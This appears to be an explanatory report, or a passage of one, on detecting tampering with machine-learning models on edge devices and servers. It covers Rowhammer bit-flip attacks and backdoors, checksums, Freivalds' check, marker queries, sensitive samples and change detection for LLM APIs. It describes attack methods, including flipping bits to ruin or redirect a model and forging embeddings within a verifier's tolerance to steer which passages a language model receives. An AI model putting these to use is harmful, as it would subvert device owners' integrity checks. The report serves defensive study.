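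The newest attacks need less knowledge of the model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (November 2026) attacked ten models without knowing their weights. Models with 8-bit weights keep a few numbers, such as the biases, at higher precision. One random flip among these numbers typically lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect on accuracy. When every chosen bit flipped as intended, the attack reduced the models to random guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs, and the typical successful run took at most 24 flips. On a real server, where flips are harder to place, median accuracy still fell to within 2.2 points of random guessing for all ten models.

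Until recently, nobody had shown Rowhammer in graphics processors' own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA workstation card and showed that a single flip could cut the accuracy of five image models by 56 to 80%. The team had switched off error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair single flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, and some got past the error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence. Both teams tested workstation cards, so their flip rates may not apply to a Jetson.

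A camera that guesses at random would soon produce implausible traffic counts. A greater threat to the toll operator is an attack that redirects the model, so that one haulier's lorries pass as cars and everything else looks normal. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes such backdoors and mentions an earlier attack, OneFlip, that needs to flip only one bit in the whole model. For language models, *TFL* (2026) set a limit of 50 flips for a targeted attack. But redirecting a model requires flipping particular bits, and *ROBBIN* cites an estimate that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable. Unintended flips nearby can also ruin the model and reveal the attack. Redirecting a model is therefore harder in practice than ruining it, although it may take fewer flips.

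Rowhammer affects DRAM, so it does not threaten the roadside vibration sensor in the same way. A microcontroller's working memory is on the chip and uses a different kind of cell.

### Sums over groups of weights

A cryptographic hash of all the weights would reveal any flipped bit, but computing one for every vehicle would slow the camera down. RADAR, the system of Li and colleagues, uses a sum that takes much less computation. It divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a 2-bit signature for each group in memory on the chip. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter this memory. Whenever the processor fetches weights from DRAM for an inference, it recomputes each group's signature and compares it with the stored one.

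To compute a signature, RADAR adds up the weights in a group after reversing the signs of some of them, as a secret key dictates. From the sum *M* it takes two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping the highest bit of a weight changes that weight by exactly 128, so it always changes S_B. Two such flips may leave S_B as it was, but if they push the sum in the same direction, they change it by 256 and S_A reveals them.

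Take a group of four weights, 5, −12, 40 and 7, with a key that reverses the sign of the second.

| Weights in memory | Sum with the key's signs | Signature (S_A, S_B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 5, −12, 40, 7 | 5 + 12 + 40 + 7 = 64 | 0, 0 |
| Highest bit of the first flipped: −123, −12, 40, 7 | −123 + 12 + 40 + 7 = −64 | 1, 1 |
| Highest bits of the first two flipped: −123, 116, 40, 7 | −123 − 116 + 40 + 7 = −192 | 1, 0 |
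| Lowest bit of the first flipped: 4, −12, 40, 7 | 4 + 12 + 40 + 7 = 63 | 0, 0 |

The third row shows why the key is needed. Without it, the original and altered weights both add up to 40, because one weight fell by 128 and the other rose by 128. An attacker who does not know the key cannot tell which pairs of flips will cancel. RADAR also builds each group from weights far apart in the layer, at a spacing that can be kept secret, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group.

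In attacks that flipped ten bits in ResNet-18, RADAR detected 9.6 of the flips on average. It then sets every weight in a suspect group to zero, which does limited harm because most weights are close to zero. Accuracy was 69.8% before the attack and 0.18% after it. Zeroing the suspect groups raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3% with groups of 128. The abstract's figure of more than 69% does not match these results. A camera could use the repaired model while it reloads the original from verified storage.

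Li and colleagues used a simulated eight-core Arm processor to compare RADAR's overhead with that of a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard code for detecting accidental errors in data.

| | ResNet-20, groups of 8 | ResNet-18, groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without a check | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
| With RADAR | 69.8 ms (5.27% longer) | 3.328 s (1.83% longer) |
| With CRC | 84.2 ms | 3.585 s |
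| Storage for RADAR's signatures | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Storage for CRC | 28.7 KB | 36.4 KB |

If each group consists of neighbouring weights instead of scattered ones, RADAR's extra time falls to 3.56% for ResNet-20 and 0.58% for ResNet-18.

RADAR's savings come from checking mainly the bits that the 2019 attack tends to flip. In 100 attacks on ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips were in the highest bit of a weight. An attacker who knows this can flip the second-highest bit instead. About 30 flips there do as much damage as ten in the highest bit, and catching them reliably takes a third signature bit. RADAR also leaves the biases unprotected, as do most defences of this type according to Abumandour and colleagues, whose attack targets the biases. In the six image and speech networks they tested, everything other than the 8-bit weights makes up 0.2–9.7% of the model's bits. A device could therefore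 use a stronger check on that small part, such as a full hash.

An intruder who controls the kernel can switch RADAR off or have it check a clean copy, a case Li and colleagues exclude. A check built into the chip would be harder to bypass. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) designed one that examines weights on their way from memory to the accelerator. To avoid using extra memory, they hide check bits in the lowest bits of the less sensitive layers, at positions that depend on a secret key. The checking circuit would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. The check bits can also be used to restore the original values. After 500 chosen bit flips reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on a ten-class test to 10.1%, restoring the values raised it to 94.9%. However, the design assumes that errors stay out of the layers carrying the check bits, which an attacker could also target.

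*BARE-AI* (2026) uses hardware counters to monitor the activations instead of checking the weights. This can reveal bit flips that shift the activations noticeably. A backdoor would presumably be hard to detect this way until its trigger appears.

### Hashing a large model on the GPU

Hashing a model of many gigabytes is slow, even if it is done only once, at loading time. Systems usually hash the model on the main processor and then copy it to the GPU, which again leaves a gap between check and use, this time inside a single machine. An attacker who can reach the GPU's memory, or the connection between the processor and the GPU, can alter the weights after the hash and before the first inference.

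Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose copying the model to the GPU first and hashing it there, where it will run. The GPU hashes many pieces in parallel and combines the results in a hash tree, like the one that protects Android's system partition. When part of the model is updated, the GPU needs to recompute only the affected branches.

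The two Intel researchers wrote the hashing code for Intel GPUs and connected it to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They say that checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measured times. The design also includes a signed hardware report that the check took place and protection of the check against tampering. Both depend on TDX Connect, a planned extension of Intel's TEE that would include accelerators in the protected region. Until TDX Connect is available, software that controls the machine could falsify the result.

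The published PyTorch example also leaves a gap between checking the model and loading it. The program reads the model file and hashes that copy on the GPU, then reads the file again to load the model into ordinary memory. An attacker could change the file between the two reads. To get the benefit of the design, a developer would have to run the model from the copy that the GPU hashed.

A hash checks the weights only at the moment it is computed, so a bit that flips afterwards goes unnoticed until the next hash. Spoczynski and Melara suggest repeating the check while the model runs. They list adapting the design to small edge devices as future work.

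### Freivalds' check on a matrix product

Correct weights do not guarantee correct results, because a compromised driver or accelerator can return arbitrary numbers. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check matrix multiplication, the step that takes the most computation.

Suppose a trusted application asks the accelerator to multiply a weight matrix *W* by a matrix of inputs *X*, and receives *Y*. It chooses a secret row of random numbers, *r*, and accepts the answer only if

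rY = (rW)X.

If *Y* equals *WX*, then *rY* equals (*rW*)*X*, because matrix multiplication is associative. The application multiplies *r* by *W*, which gives a single row, and then multiplies that row by *X*. This takes less work than computing *WX*.

In this example, W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8] and r = (1, 2), where semicolons separate rows. The correct product is Y = WX = [19 22; 43 50].

- Left side: rY = (1·19 + 2·43, 1·22 + 2·50) = (105, 122).
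- Right side: rW = (1·1 + 2·3, 1·2 + 2·4) = (7, 10), and (7, 10)X = (7·5 + 10·7, 7·6 + 10·8) = (105, 122).

If the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50, the left side becomes (105, 124) and the application rejects the answer. The application must keep *r* secret, because someone who knows it can build a wrong answer that passes. For example, adding 2 to the 22 and subtracting 1 from the 50 gives [19 24; 43 49], and the left side is again (105, 122), since 24 + 2·49 = 122.

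An attacker who doesn't know *r* can get a wrong answer accepted only by chance. Let *D* be the difference between the returned matrix and the correct one. The answer passes if rD = 0 and fails otherwise, so a correct answer always passes. If the answer is wrong, some column of *D* has a nonzero entry, say in row *i*. Once the other random numbers are fixed, at most one value of rᵢ makes that column's entry in rD zero. If the application draws each number from a set of *s* values, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is therefore at most 1/s. Repeating the check *k* times with fresh random rows reduces this bound to 1/sᵏ.

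Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is one billion multiplications compared with three million.

### Slalom's use of the check

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses Freivalds' check to let a TEE hand a network's matrix multiplications and other linear steps to an untrusted GPU. The TEE checks each result and computes the nonlinear steps itself. In VGG16, a large image classifier, the nonlinear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation.

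The weights do not change between inferences, so the TEE can compute *rW* once and keep it. Checking a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then takes 2,000 multiplications, a tenth of what Soter's fingerprint check needs. In Slalom, *r* and *rW* never leave the TEE, so an intruder has no fingerprints to recognise. Tramèr and Boneh reuse the same *r* for many checks, and show that *n* uses multiply the chance of missing an error by at most *n*.

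Because the TEE computed *rW* from the correct weights, the check also catches flipped bits in the GPU's copy of the weights whenever they change a result. The TEE does not need the weights during inference, which reduces the data it works with for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. That is still too much for the 14.7 MB of secure memory on the HiKey 960 board, though smaller networks need less.

The check requires exact arithmetic, since rounding would make the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU computes correctly. Slalom therefore converts inputs and weights to integers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%, and calculates modulo a prime slightly below 2²⁴. It draws random numbers from about a million values and checks each layer twice. For a network of 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is below 1 in 22 billion.

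Tramèr and Boneh measured Slalom's speed on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX and an NVIDIA GPU. The table shows how many times faster Slalom was than running the whole network inside the TEE. The last column gives the speedup when the TEE also disguises the inputs so that the GPU cannot read them.

| Network | Results checked | Results checked and inputs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Up to 20.3 | 10.7 |
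| MobileNet, designed for phones | 3.6 | Not reported |
| MobileNet with some nonlinear steps removed | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNets of 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

MobileNet gains least because it does little arithmetic for each number passed between layers, while the time the check takes depends on how many such numbers there are. An edge camera is likely to run a similar network. Slalom is also slower than an unprotected GPU, which ran at least 50 times as fast as the TEE alone. These results are from 2018, on one desktop TEE. A Jetson would have to move data between TrustZone's two worlds at every layer, so its gain could be quite different.

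Slalom does not check the input, so an intruder could still replace the camera's frame before it reaches the TEE.

### Exact recomputation on an edge accelerator

A device with spare computing power can check a calculation without special mathematics by repeating it and comparing the results. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, November 2026) measured the overhead of doing this on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L neural processor attached.

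The device here runs a language model, rather than a classifier, to answer questions from a local collection of documents. For each passage, the collection stores an embedding vector, a list of numbers whose direction represents the meaning of the text. The device turns each question into a vector too, and gives the language model the passages whose vectors point in the most similar directions. Updates arrive with the vectors already computed. A signature proves who sent them, but a dishonest publisher could attach a false vector to a harmless passage to control which passages the language model receives. The device can detect this by recomputing each vector from the text and comparing it with the one supplied.

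Recomputing eight vectors a second on the neural processor slowed the language model by 1.3%. An earlier study by the same two researchers found that doing this work on the main processor slowed the model by 23 to 31%. Processing all 1,745 passages took 3.4 seconds instead of 72.9, but running the neural processor at full speed slowed the language model by 35.6%.

### Why a tolerance lets forgeries through

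Computers that haven't been tampered with can still get different results from such a calculation. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. If a computer kept three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The neural processor adds a larger difference because it works with 8-bit integers.

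An obvious remedy is to accept any vector that is close enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the limit so that 99.9% of untampered vectors from the neural processor would pass when compared with floating-point versions. That limit allowed differences in direction of up to 38 degrees.

Their earlier paper, *Signed but Steerable* (2026), shows how an attacker can exploit such a limit. Suppose a question's vector lies 40 degrees from the correct passage's vector and 52 degrees from the nearest wrong one, a margin of 12 degrees. The attacker turns the wrong passage's vector 38 degrees towards the question's, which leaves it 14 degrees away, so it ranks first. The verifier accepts the altered vector because 38 degrees is within the limit. In general, an attacker can displace the correct passage whenever the margin is smaller than the limit.

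With a tolerance of 38 degrees, this was possible for essentially every question whose correct passage had ranked first, in all five document collections tested. In a trial on the device, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%. That trial applied the 38 degrees to a different embedding model from the one on the neural processor, so it illustrates the danger but may not predict the exact loss. Even a tolerance as small as floating-point rounding noise exposed up to 5.5% of questions, mostly because the collections contained duplicate documents. Without exact duplicates, the figure was at most 1.2%.

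If the toll camera's verifier accepts scores that differ by 0.03 from its own, an attacker can also change the label from "lorry" to "car" when the true scores are 0.51 and 0.49. Only close decisions are at risk, and the operator can estimate how many there are from the camera's past scores. The operator could avoid the problem by using the verifier's label whenever it differs from the camera's.

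Exact comparison removes the tolerance. The Hailo chip returned identical bits in five repetitions, with 1, 8 or 32 inputs at a time, and after a restart of the program. A device can therefore reject a vector over a single differing bit, but only if the reference comes from a computation that produces the same bits. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested one chip and do not know whether a second chip of the same model would produce the same bits. For now, a device can safely compare only with references that it made itself. These comparisons can reveal later changes to its stored vectors, but not a false vector from the publisher. The device can still protect its answers from such a vector by discarding the publisher's version and using its own.

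A firmware or software update may change the bits, so the device would have to make new references afterwards. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which sells software in this field and funded the study. Hailo gave permission to publish the results but did not help design the tests.

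## Detecting tampering from the model's answers

Every defence described so far needs something inside the device, such as fuses the maker has burned, a protected region of the processor, or a signing key that intruders cannot reach. Many cheap cameras have none of these. In 2019 Le Merrer and Trédan proposed a check that uses only the device's existing classification interface. The owner sends the model a few carefully chosen inputs and compares its labels with those the original model gave.

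### The argument for querying the model

Le Merrer and Trédan note that the owner needs access to the device to inspect its software directly, and that remote attestation requires a protocol both sides support. Small connected devices also have little computing power to spare for protection, and flaws in their software are common and hard to fix.

Altering a classifier, however, affects its answers. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions with different labels. The borders between these regions are its decision boundaries, where two labels share the highest probability. Suppose a very simple model for the toll road considers only a vehicle's length in metres and answers "lorry" when

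0.5 × length − 3 > 0.

The boundary lies at 6 metres. If an attacker changes the 0.5 to 0.48, it moves to 6.25 metres. A 4-metre car and a 12-metre lorry keep their labels, but the label of a 6.1-metre vehicle changes from "lorry" to "car". An image classifier has far more inputs and weights, but altering the weights moves its boundaries in much the same way.

Trying every possible input would reveal any alteration that changes an answer, but there are far too many inputs to try. Even with images of only 28 × 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities. The owner therefore looks for inputs, like the 6.1-metre vehicle, whose labels are likely to change if someone alters the weights. Le Merrer and Trédan call these markers. Ideally, a single marker would change its label under every possible attack, but they think finding one is very unlikely with the present understanding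 of neural networks, so they use sets of markers.

Before deployment, the owner runs the markers through the original model, records the labels and keeps both secret. Later, the owner sends the same markers to the device. If any label differs, something has changed. The recorded labels don't have to be correct, because the test only compares the device's answers with the original model's.

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the device returns only a label. Probabilities would make tampering easier to detect, but they also help thieves copy a model, so an owner may have good reason to withhold them.

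### Why not hash the weights?

Comparing hashes detects a change to even a single bit, including alterations that markers miss because none of their labels change. Le Merrer and Trédan agree that comparing hashes is more straightforward, but note that many owners cannot access the model to do so. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) presents a similar test for models on rented cloud servers. It adds that a dishonest host can keep the original model to pass any inspection while serving customers a different one.

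Whether a hash or a set of markers is the better check depends on which software computes the hash. If a trusted application on the toll camera hashes the weights it is about to use, the hash is stronger evidence about those weights than any set of markers. If only ordinary software can report a hash, markers are harder to fake than the hash, because an intruder has to recognise them and supply the original model's answers.

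Besides the weights, a query tests the preprocessing code, the runtime and the code that turns scores into a label. A shifted crop or an altered threshold could therefore change a marker's label without changing the hash of the weights. Le Merrer and Trédan altered only weights in their experiments, so their results do not show how often markers would reveal such changes.

Oesch and colleagues returned to the argument in November 2026. They recommend canaries, which are inputs with known correct answers, and consider them most important against a backdoor in an official release. Such a release passes every signature and hash check. Markers would not reveal the backdoor either, because their expected labels would come from the backdoored model.

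The toll camera normally processes images only from its own sensor, so the operator would have to add a way for it to accept stored test images. Someone could instead hold a printed picture in front of the lens, which would also test the sensor. But a print does not reproduce the exact pixel values that many markers depend on.

### Four ways to choose markers

Le Merrer and Trédan compare three methods with the obvious approach of using ordinary test images.

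| Method | How the owner gets a marker | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test images (SM) | Picks an ordinary test image at random | Sample inputs |
| Random grid (GRID) | Makes each pixel black or white at random | The input format |
| Weight noise (WGHT) | Adds small random numbers to all the weights and keeps a test image whose label changes | Sample inputs and the original weights |
| Boundary (BADV) | Alters a test image just enough to change its label | Sample inputs and the full original model |

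With every method, the owner also needs the original model's labels for the chosen inputs.

GRID produces images that look like television static. Training pushes a model towards correct labels for realistic images, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden tries to preserve those labels. Little constrains the labels of images that resemble nothing in the training data, so the decision boundaries around them can move more freely when someone alters the weights.

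WGHT simulates an attack to find marker images. The owner changes each weight by a random amount between −ε and +ε and records which test images the model then labels differently. When ε is small, only the most sensitive images change label. In the experiments, an ε of 0.07 for two networks and 0.245 for another was enough to find just over 100 markers.

BADV uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of altering an image slightly so that a model mislabels it. The method works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small step in that direction:

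x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here *x* is the original image, *J* is the model's error on it, and ∇ₓJ shows how that error changes with each pixel. An attacker would choose a fairly large ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 is enough to make a model mislabel 97.5% of the test images in a standard set of handwritten digits. The owner starts with a small ε and raises it only until the model changes its label for enough images. These images have barely crossed a boundary, so a slight movement of that boundary can change their label again.

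### How many markers an owner needs

Let *p* be the probability that an alteration changes the label of one marker, or triggers it. If markers trigger independently, the probability that none of *s* markers triggers is (1 − p)^s. The probability of detecting the alteration is therefore

c = 1 − (1 − p)^s.

Solving for *s* gives the number of queries needed for a chosen confidence *c*:

s ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

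| Chance that one marker triggers | Queries for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 459 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give 6 queries for p = 0.5 and 458 for p = 0.01 because they round down. Six queries at p = 0.5 give only a 98.4% chance of detection.

Comparing labels with the original model's takes fewer frames than measuring accuracy. In the earlier example, the toll operator needed roughly a thousand hand-labelled frames to notice that accuracy had fallen by 2.6 points. For accuracy to fall that far, at least 2.6% of labels must change. With p = 0.026 in the formula, an operator who sends 175 randomly chosen frames has a 99% chance of seeing at least one different label, and nobody has to label the frames by hand.

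Le Merrer and Trédan tested GRID on a trojaned digit classifier whose accuracy had fallen only from 93.97% to 93.40%. The trojan changed the classifier's answers to 45.6% of the GRID markers and 5.2% of ordinary test images. According to the formula, ten GRID markers would detect this trojan about 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images. A second version of the trojan gave nearly the same rates.

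However, markers may not trigger independently. An alteration might move only the boundary between vans and lorries, and then markers near the boundary between cars and vans would all keep their labels. As an extreme case, suppose half of all alterations trigger every marker and the other half trigger none. The average *p* is 0.5, so the formula gives a 99% chance of detection from seven queries, but even a thousand queries would detect only half of the alterations. An owner can reduce this risk by spreading the markers over many pairs of labels and testing whole sets of markers against many kinds of alteration.

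The formula covers only missed alterations. Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false alarms cannot happen if the original model always gives the same input the same label. On real hardware, the rounding differences described earlier can change the label of a marker very close to a boundary and so cause a false alarm. The operator should therefore record the expected labels on a trusted camera with the same chip and software. As He and colleagues point out, their test cannot tell a malicious change from an approved one, so the owner needs new test inputs after every update to the model.

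### Tests on handwritten digits

Most of the experiments by Le Merrer and Trédan used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained three networks with different designs: a simple layered network, a convolutional network of the kind common in image recognition, and a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence. All three labelled between 98.4% and 99.4% of the test images correctly. Besides the trojan, which they tested on a separate network, they made four alterations:

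- **Quantisation** stores each weight with 8 bits instead of 32.
- **Flooring** sets weights below a threshold to zero to save space.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training, here on 300 images.
- **Watermarking** trains the model to give particular answers to particular inputs, so that its owner can later prove ownership.

Owners make all of these changes themselves, but any change made after deployment without their approval counts as tampering. None of the alterations lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

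The researchers used 100 markers at a time and repeated each experiment ten times. An ordinary test image revealed the alteration less than 2% of the time, whatever the network or alteration. Sets of 100 ordinary images failed to reveal some alterations, including the quantisation of two of the networks.

BADV did best on average. On the recurrent network, flooring triggered 79% of its markers and watermarking triggered 86%. WGHT did very well on the simple network, where fine-tuning triggered half of its markers, but poorly on the recurrent one. GRID came second overall even though it uses no knowledge of the model, which makes it attractive to an owner who bought a compiled model and cannot read its weights.

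### Alterations that went undetected

To find the limits of the method, Le Merrer and Trédan applied flooring to the simple network in very small steps. At a threshold of 0.003, the weights had changed but accuracy was still 98.49%, and they found no test image that revealed the alteration. At 0.004, accuracy had changed by about 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000, but none of the 100 markers revealed the alteration. A larger or better set of markers might have done so. To detect the alteration at 0.003, the owner would need inputs from outside the test set, and there may be none that reveal it.

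When the flooring was stronger but still mild, between 1% and 10% of the WGHT markers triggered, compared with 0.01% to about 0.5% of ordinary images. An owner using ordinary images would need about 100 times as many queries to detect tampering with the same confidence.

The researchers then tested WGHT on five large image models, from MobileNet with 4.3 million weights to VGG19 with 144 million. They used photographs of people the models had not learned to recognise, which is acceptable because only changes in the answers matter. Neither WGHT nor ordinary images detected flooring at a threshold of 0.00001, and only WGHT detected it at the next threshold. At every higher threshold, more WGHT markers than ordinary images detected it, up to 15 times as many on VGG19.

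These larger tests cover only flooring. Le Merrer and Trédan motivate their paper with a trojaned VGG-Face model but do not include it in these tests, so their evidence on trojans comes from the small digit classifier.

### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues did test the VGG-Face trojan. They look for inputs that make the model's output as sensitive as possible to its weights. Let f(W, x) be the output for input *x* with weights *W*. If an attacker changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the output changes by approximately

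f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ (∂f/∂W) · Δw.

The owner does not know Δw in advance, but can choose an *x* for which the derivatives ∂f/∂W are large. He and colleagues therefore maximise

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight under consideration. A large sum makes a change in the output likely but does not guarantee it, because the effects of several altered weights can cancel out.

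The toll-road model that uses only length shows what this criterion favours. Suppose the model turns its score into a probability of "lorry" with the common formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The table shows how fast that probability changes as the weight moves away from 0.5.

| Length of vehicle | Probability of "lorry" | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 6.1 m | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 12 m | 0.95 | 0.54 |

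A longer vehicle magnifies the effect of any change in the weight on the model's score, but at 12 metres the probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that it hardly changes. The input near the decision boundary is the most sensitive of the three.

To make a sensitive sample, the owner starts with an ordinary photograph and changes its pixels step by step to increase *S*, stopping before the picture looks noticeably different. He et al. considered only the weights in the last layer, because every attack they knew of altered that layer.

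One sample cannot reveal changes to every weight. If a neuron outputs zero for a given picture, small changes to the weights on its outgoing connections have no effect on the answer. He et al. therefore generated 100 samples and picked a few that together activated as many neurons as possible. For VGG-Face, ten samples activated 80.5% of the 4,096 neurons they considered.

The table shows how often at least one sample changed its label when the model returned only its top label.

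| Alteration | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in VGG-Face | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs given any wrong label | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs labelled as a 100 km/h limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights reduced from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

In the stop-sign attack with any wrong label, querying the model with two ordinary images detected the alteration only 10.6% of the time. The last row also shows the benefit of choosing samples that complement each other. If the samples were independent and each had a 50.3% chance of detecting the alteration, two queries would detect it 75% of the time and three would detect it 88% of the time, well below the measured rates.

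The published version of the work, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), reports detection rates above 99.95% and no false alarms. For VGG-Face, the team repeated the test 10,000 times with different choices of samples. The rates therefore measure how reliably the samples detect the attacks tested, not how likely they are to detect a new one.

When the model returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sample detected all four alterations every time. A toll operator could therefore have the camera return several labels, but only to queries that carry the operator's signature.

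### Markers from a generative model

The sensitive-sample method needs the original weights, which a customer who licenses a model may never see. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs only the original model's predictions and some sample data. Like He and colleagues' method, it was meant for cloud services, but a toll operator using a supplier's compiled model would be in a similar position to a cloud customer.

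PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a short code and to rebuild the image from it. Changing the code slightly changes features such as texture or colour while keeping the picture realistic. The method works as follows:

1. It compresses a sample image into a code.
2. It searches for the smallest change to the code that makes the original model give the rebuilt image a different label.
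3. It makes many new images with random changes of about that size, so that some fall just inside the boundary and others just outside.
4. It discards images that look too different from real ones, and stores the rest with the original model's labels.

In tests on digits and small colour photographs, one such image detected the altered model 59% of the time, two images about 95% and five images 100%, averaged over three backdoor attacks. When the researchers pruned 20% of a model's weights, two of their images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples and less than 10% for two ordinary images. These alterations are much larger than the smallest ones Le Merrer and Trédan tried, so the 100% figure may not extend to subtle edits.

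The paper also reports that making one test image of a face takes about 1 second with PublicCheck and 369 seconds with sensitive samples, but the two figures are not quite equivalent. The 1 second is for a coarse setting that needs nine images for full detection, while the setting used for the main results takes about 9 seconds per image. The 369 seconds include making ten sensitive samples for each one kept. Without this selection, a sample takes about 30 seconds. PublicCheck is still faster, but it requires training the autoencoder first.

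Hoque, Riya and colleagues (November 2026) compared five methods on the same models in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. They made 270 altered versions of image classifiers, using six kinds of alteration, including backdoors, bit flips and pruning. The table shows how much more often the label changed for each method's test inputs than for ordinary images.

| Method | Inputs it looks for | Advantage over ordinary images |
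|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Near steep boundaries, where the top scores are high and almost equal | 42.3 points |
| IBSF | Near places where the boundaries of several classes meet | 38.7 points |
| PublicCheck | Realistic images near a boundary | 22.3 points |
| MiSentry | Those on which many altered copies of the model disagree with the original | 13.7 points |
| SSF | Those most sensitive to small changes in the last layer, as with sensitive samples | 5.9 points |

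All five methods beat ordinary images, but by very different margins. SSF's small advantage suggests that the high detection rates He and colleagues reported may depend on the attacks and models they chose. An average over many alterations can also hide some that a method nearly always misses. Hoque and colleagues mainly studied whether a dishonest host can recognise the test inputs, a separate problem that affects all these methods.

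### Language models behind an interface

Le Merrer and Trédan have since worked on detecting changes in language models that companies serve over the internet. For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers in a method called LT.

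LT sends the single letter "x" several times on each of two occasions, requesting one token of output each time, and averages the log probability of each token. Suppose two tokens average −0.70 and −1.20 on the first occasion, and −0.74 and −1.28 on the second. The mean difference is (0.04 + 0.08)/2 = 0.06. To test whether this is large, LT repeatedly splits all the responses at random into two groups and recomputes the difference. If random splits rarely give a difference of 0.06 or more, the model has probably changed.

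LT needs this statistical test because rounding on a busy server varies between requests, so an unchanged model does not always return the same numbers.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The alterations included fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, and some were very small. The table compares LT with two earlier approaches. A detection score of 1 means a method always separates changed from unchanged models, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

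| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

LT reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while MET needed half the weights to be missing. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

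Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT, again uses the idea of a decision boundary. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens tie for the highest score. It also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token, as low as possible.

With two leading tokens, the strength of the evidence that one query gives about a small change is proportional to

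p(1 − p) / T²,

where *T* is the temperature and *p* the probability of one of the two tokens. If their scores are equal, *p* is 0.5 at any temperature, and at T = 0.01 the expression equals 2,500. If the scores differ by just 0.2, the model almost always chooses the same token, and the expression falls to about 0.00002. A low temperature therefore makes border inputs extremely informative and other prompts almost useless.

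Exact ties between the top tokens' scores should almost never occur, but computers store scores with limited precision, and small fluctuations on a server can change which of two close tokens scores highest. B3IT finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five border inputs three times each. If the model has changed, it usually returns the same token every time for a given input.

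An unchanged model can also give the same token three times in a row. If two tokens are equally likely, this happens in a quarter of checks for any one prompt, but in only one check in 1,024 for all five prompts at once. B3IT averages the results over the five prompts.

On nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only tokens cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another.

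### What carries over to language models on devices

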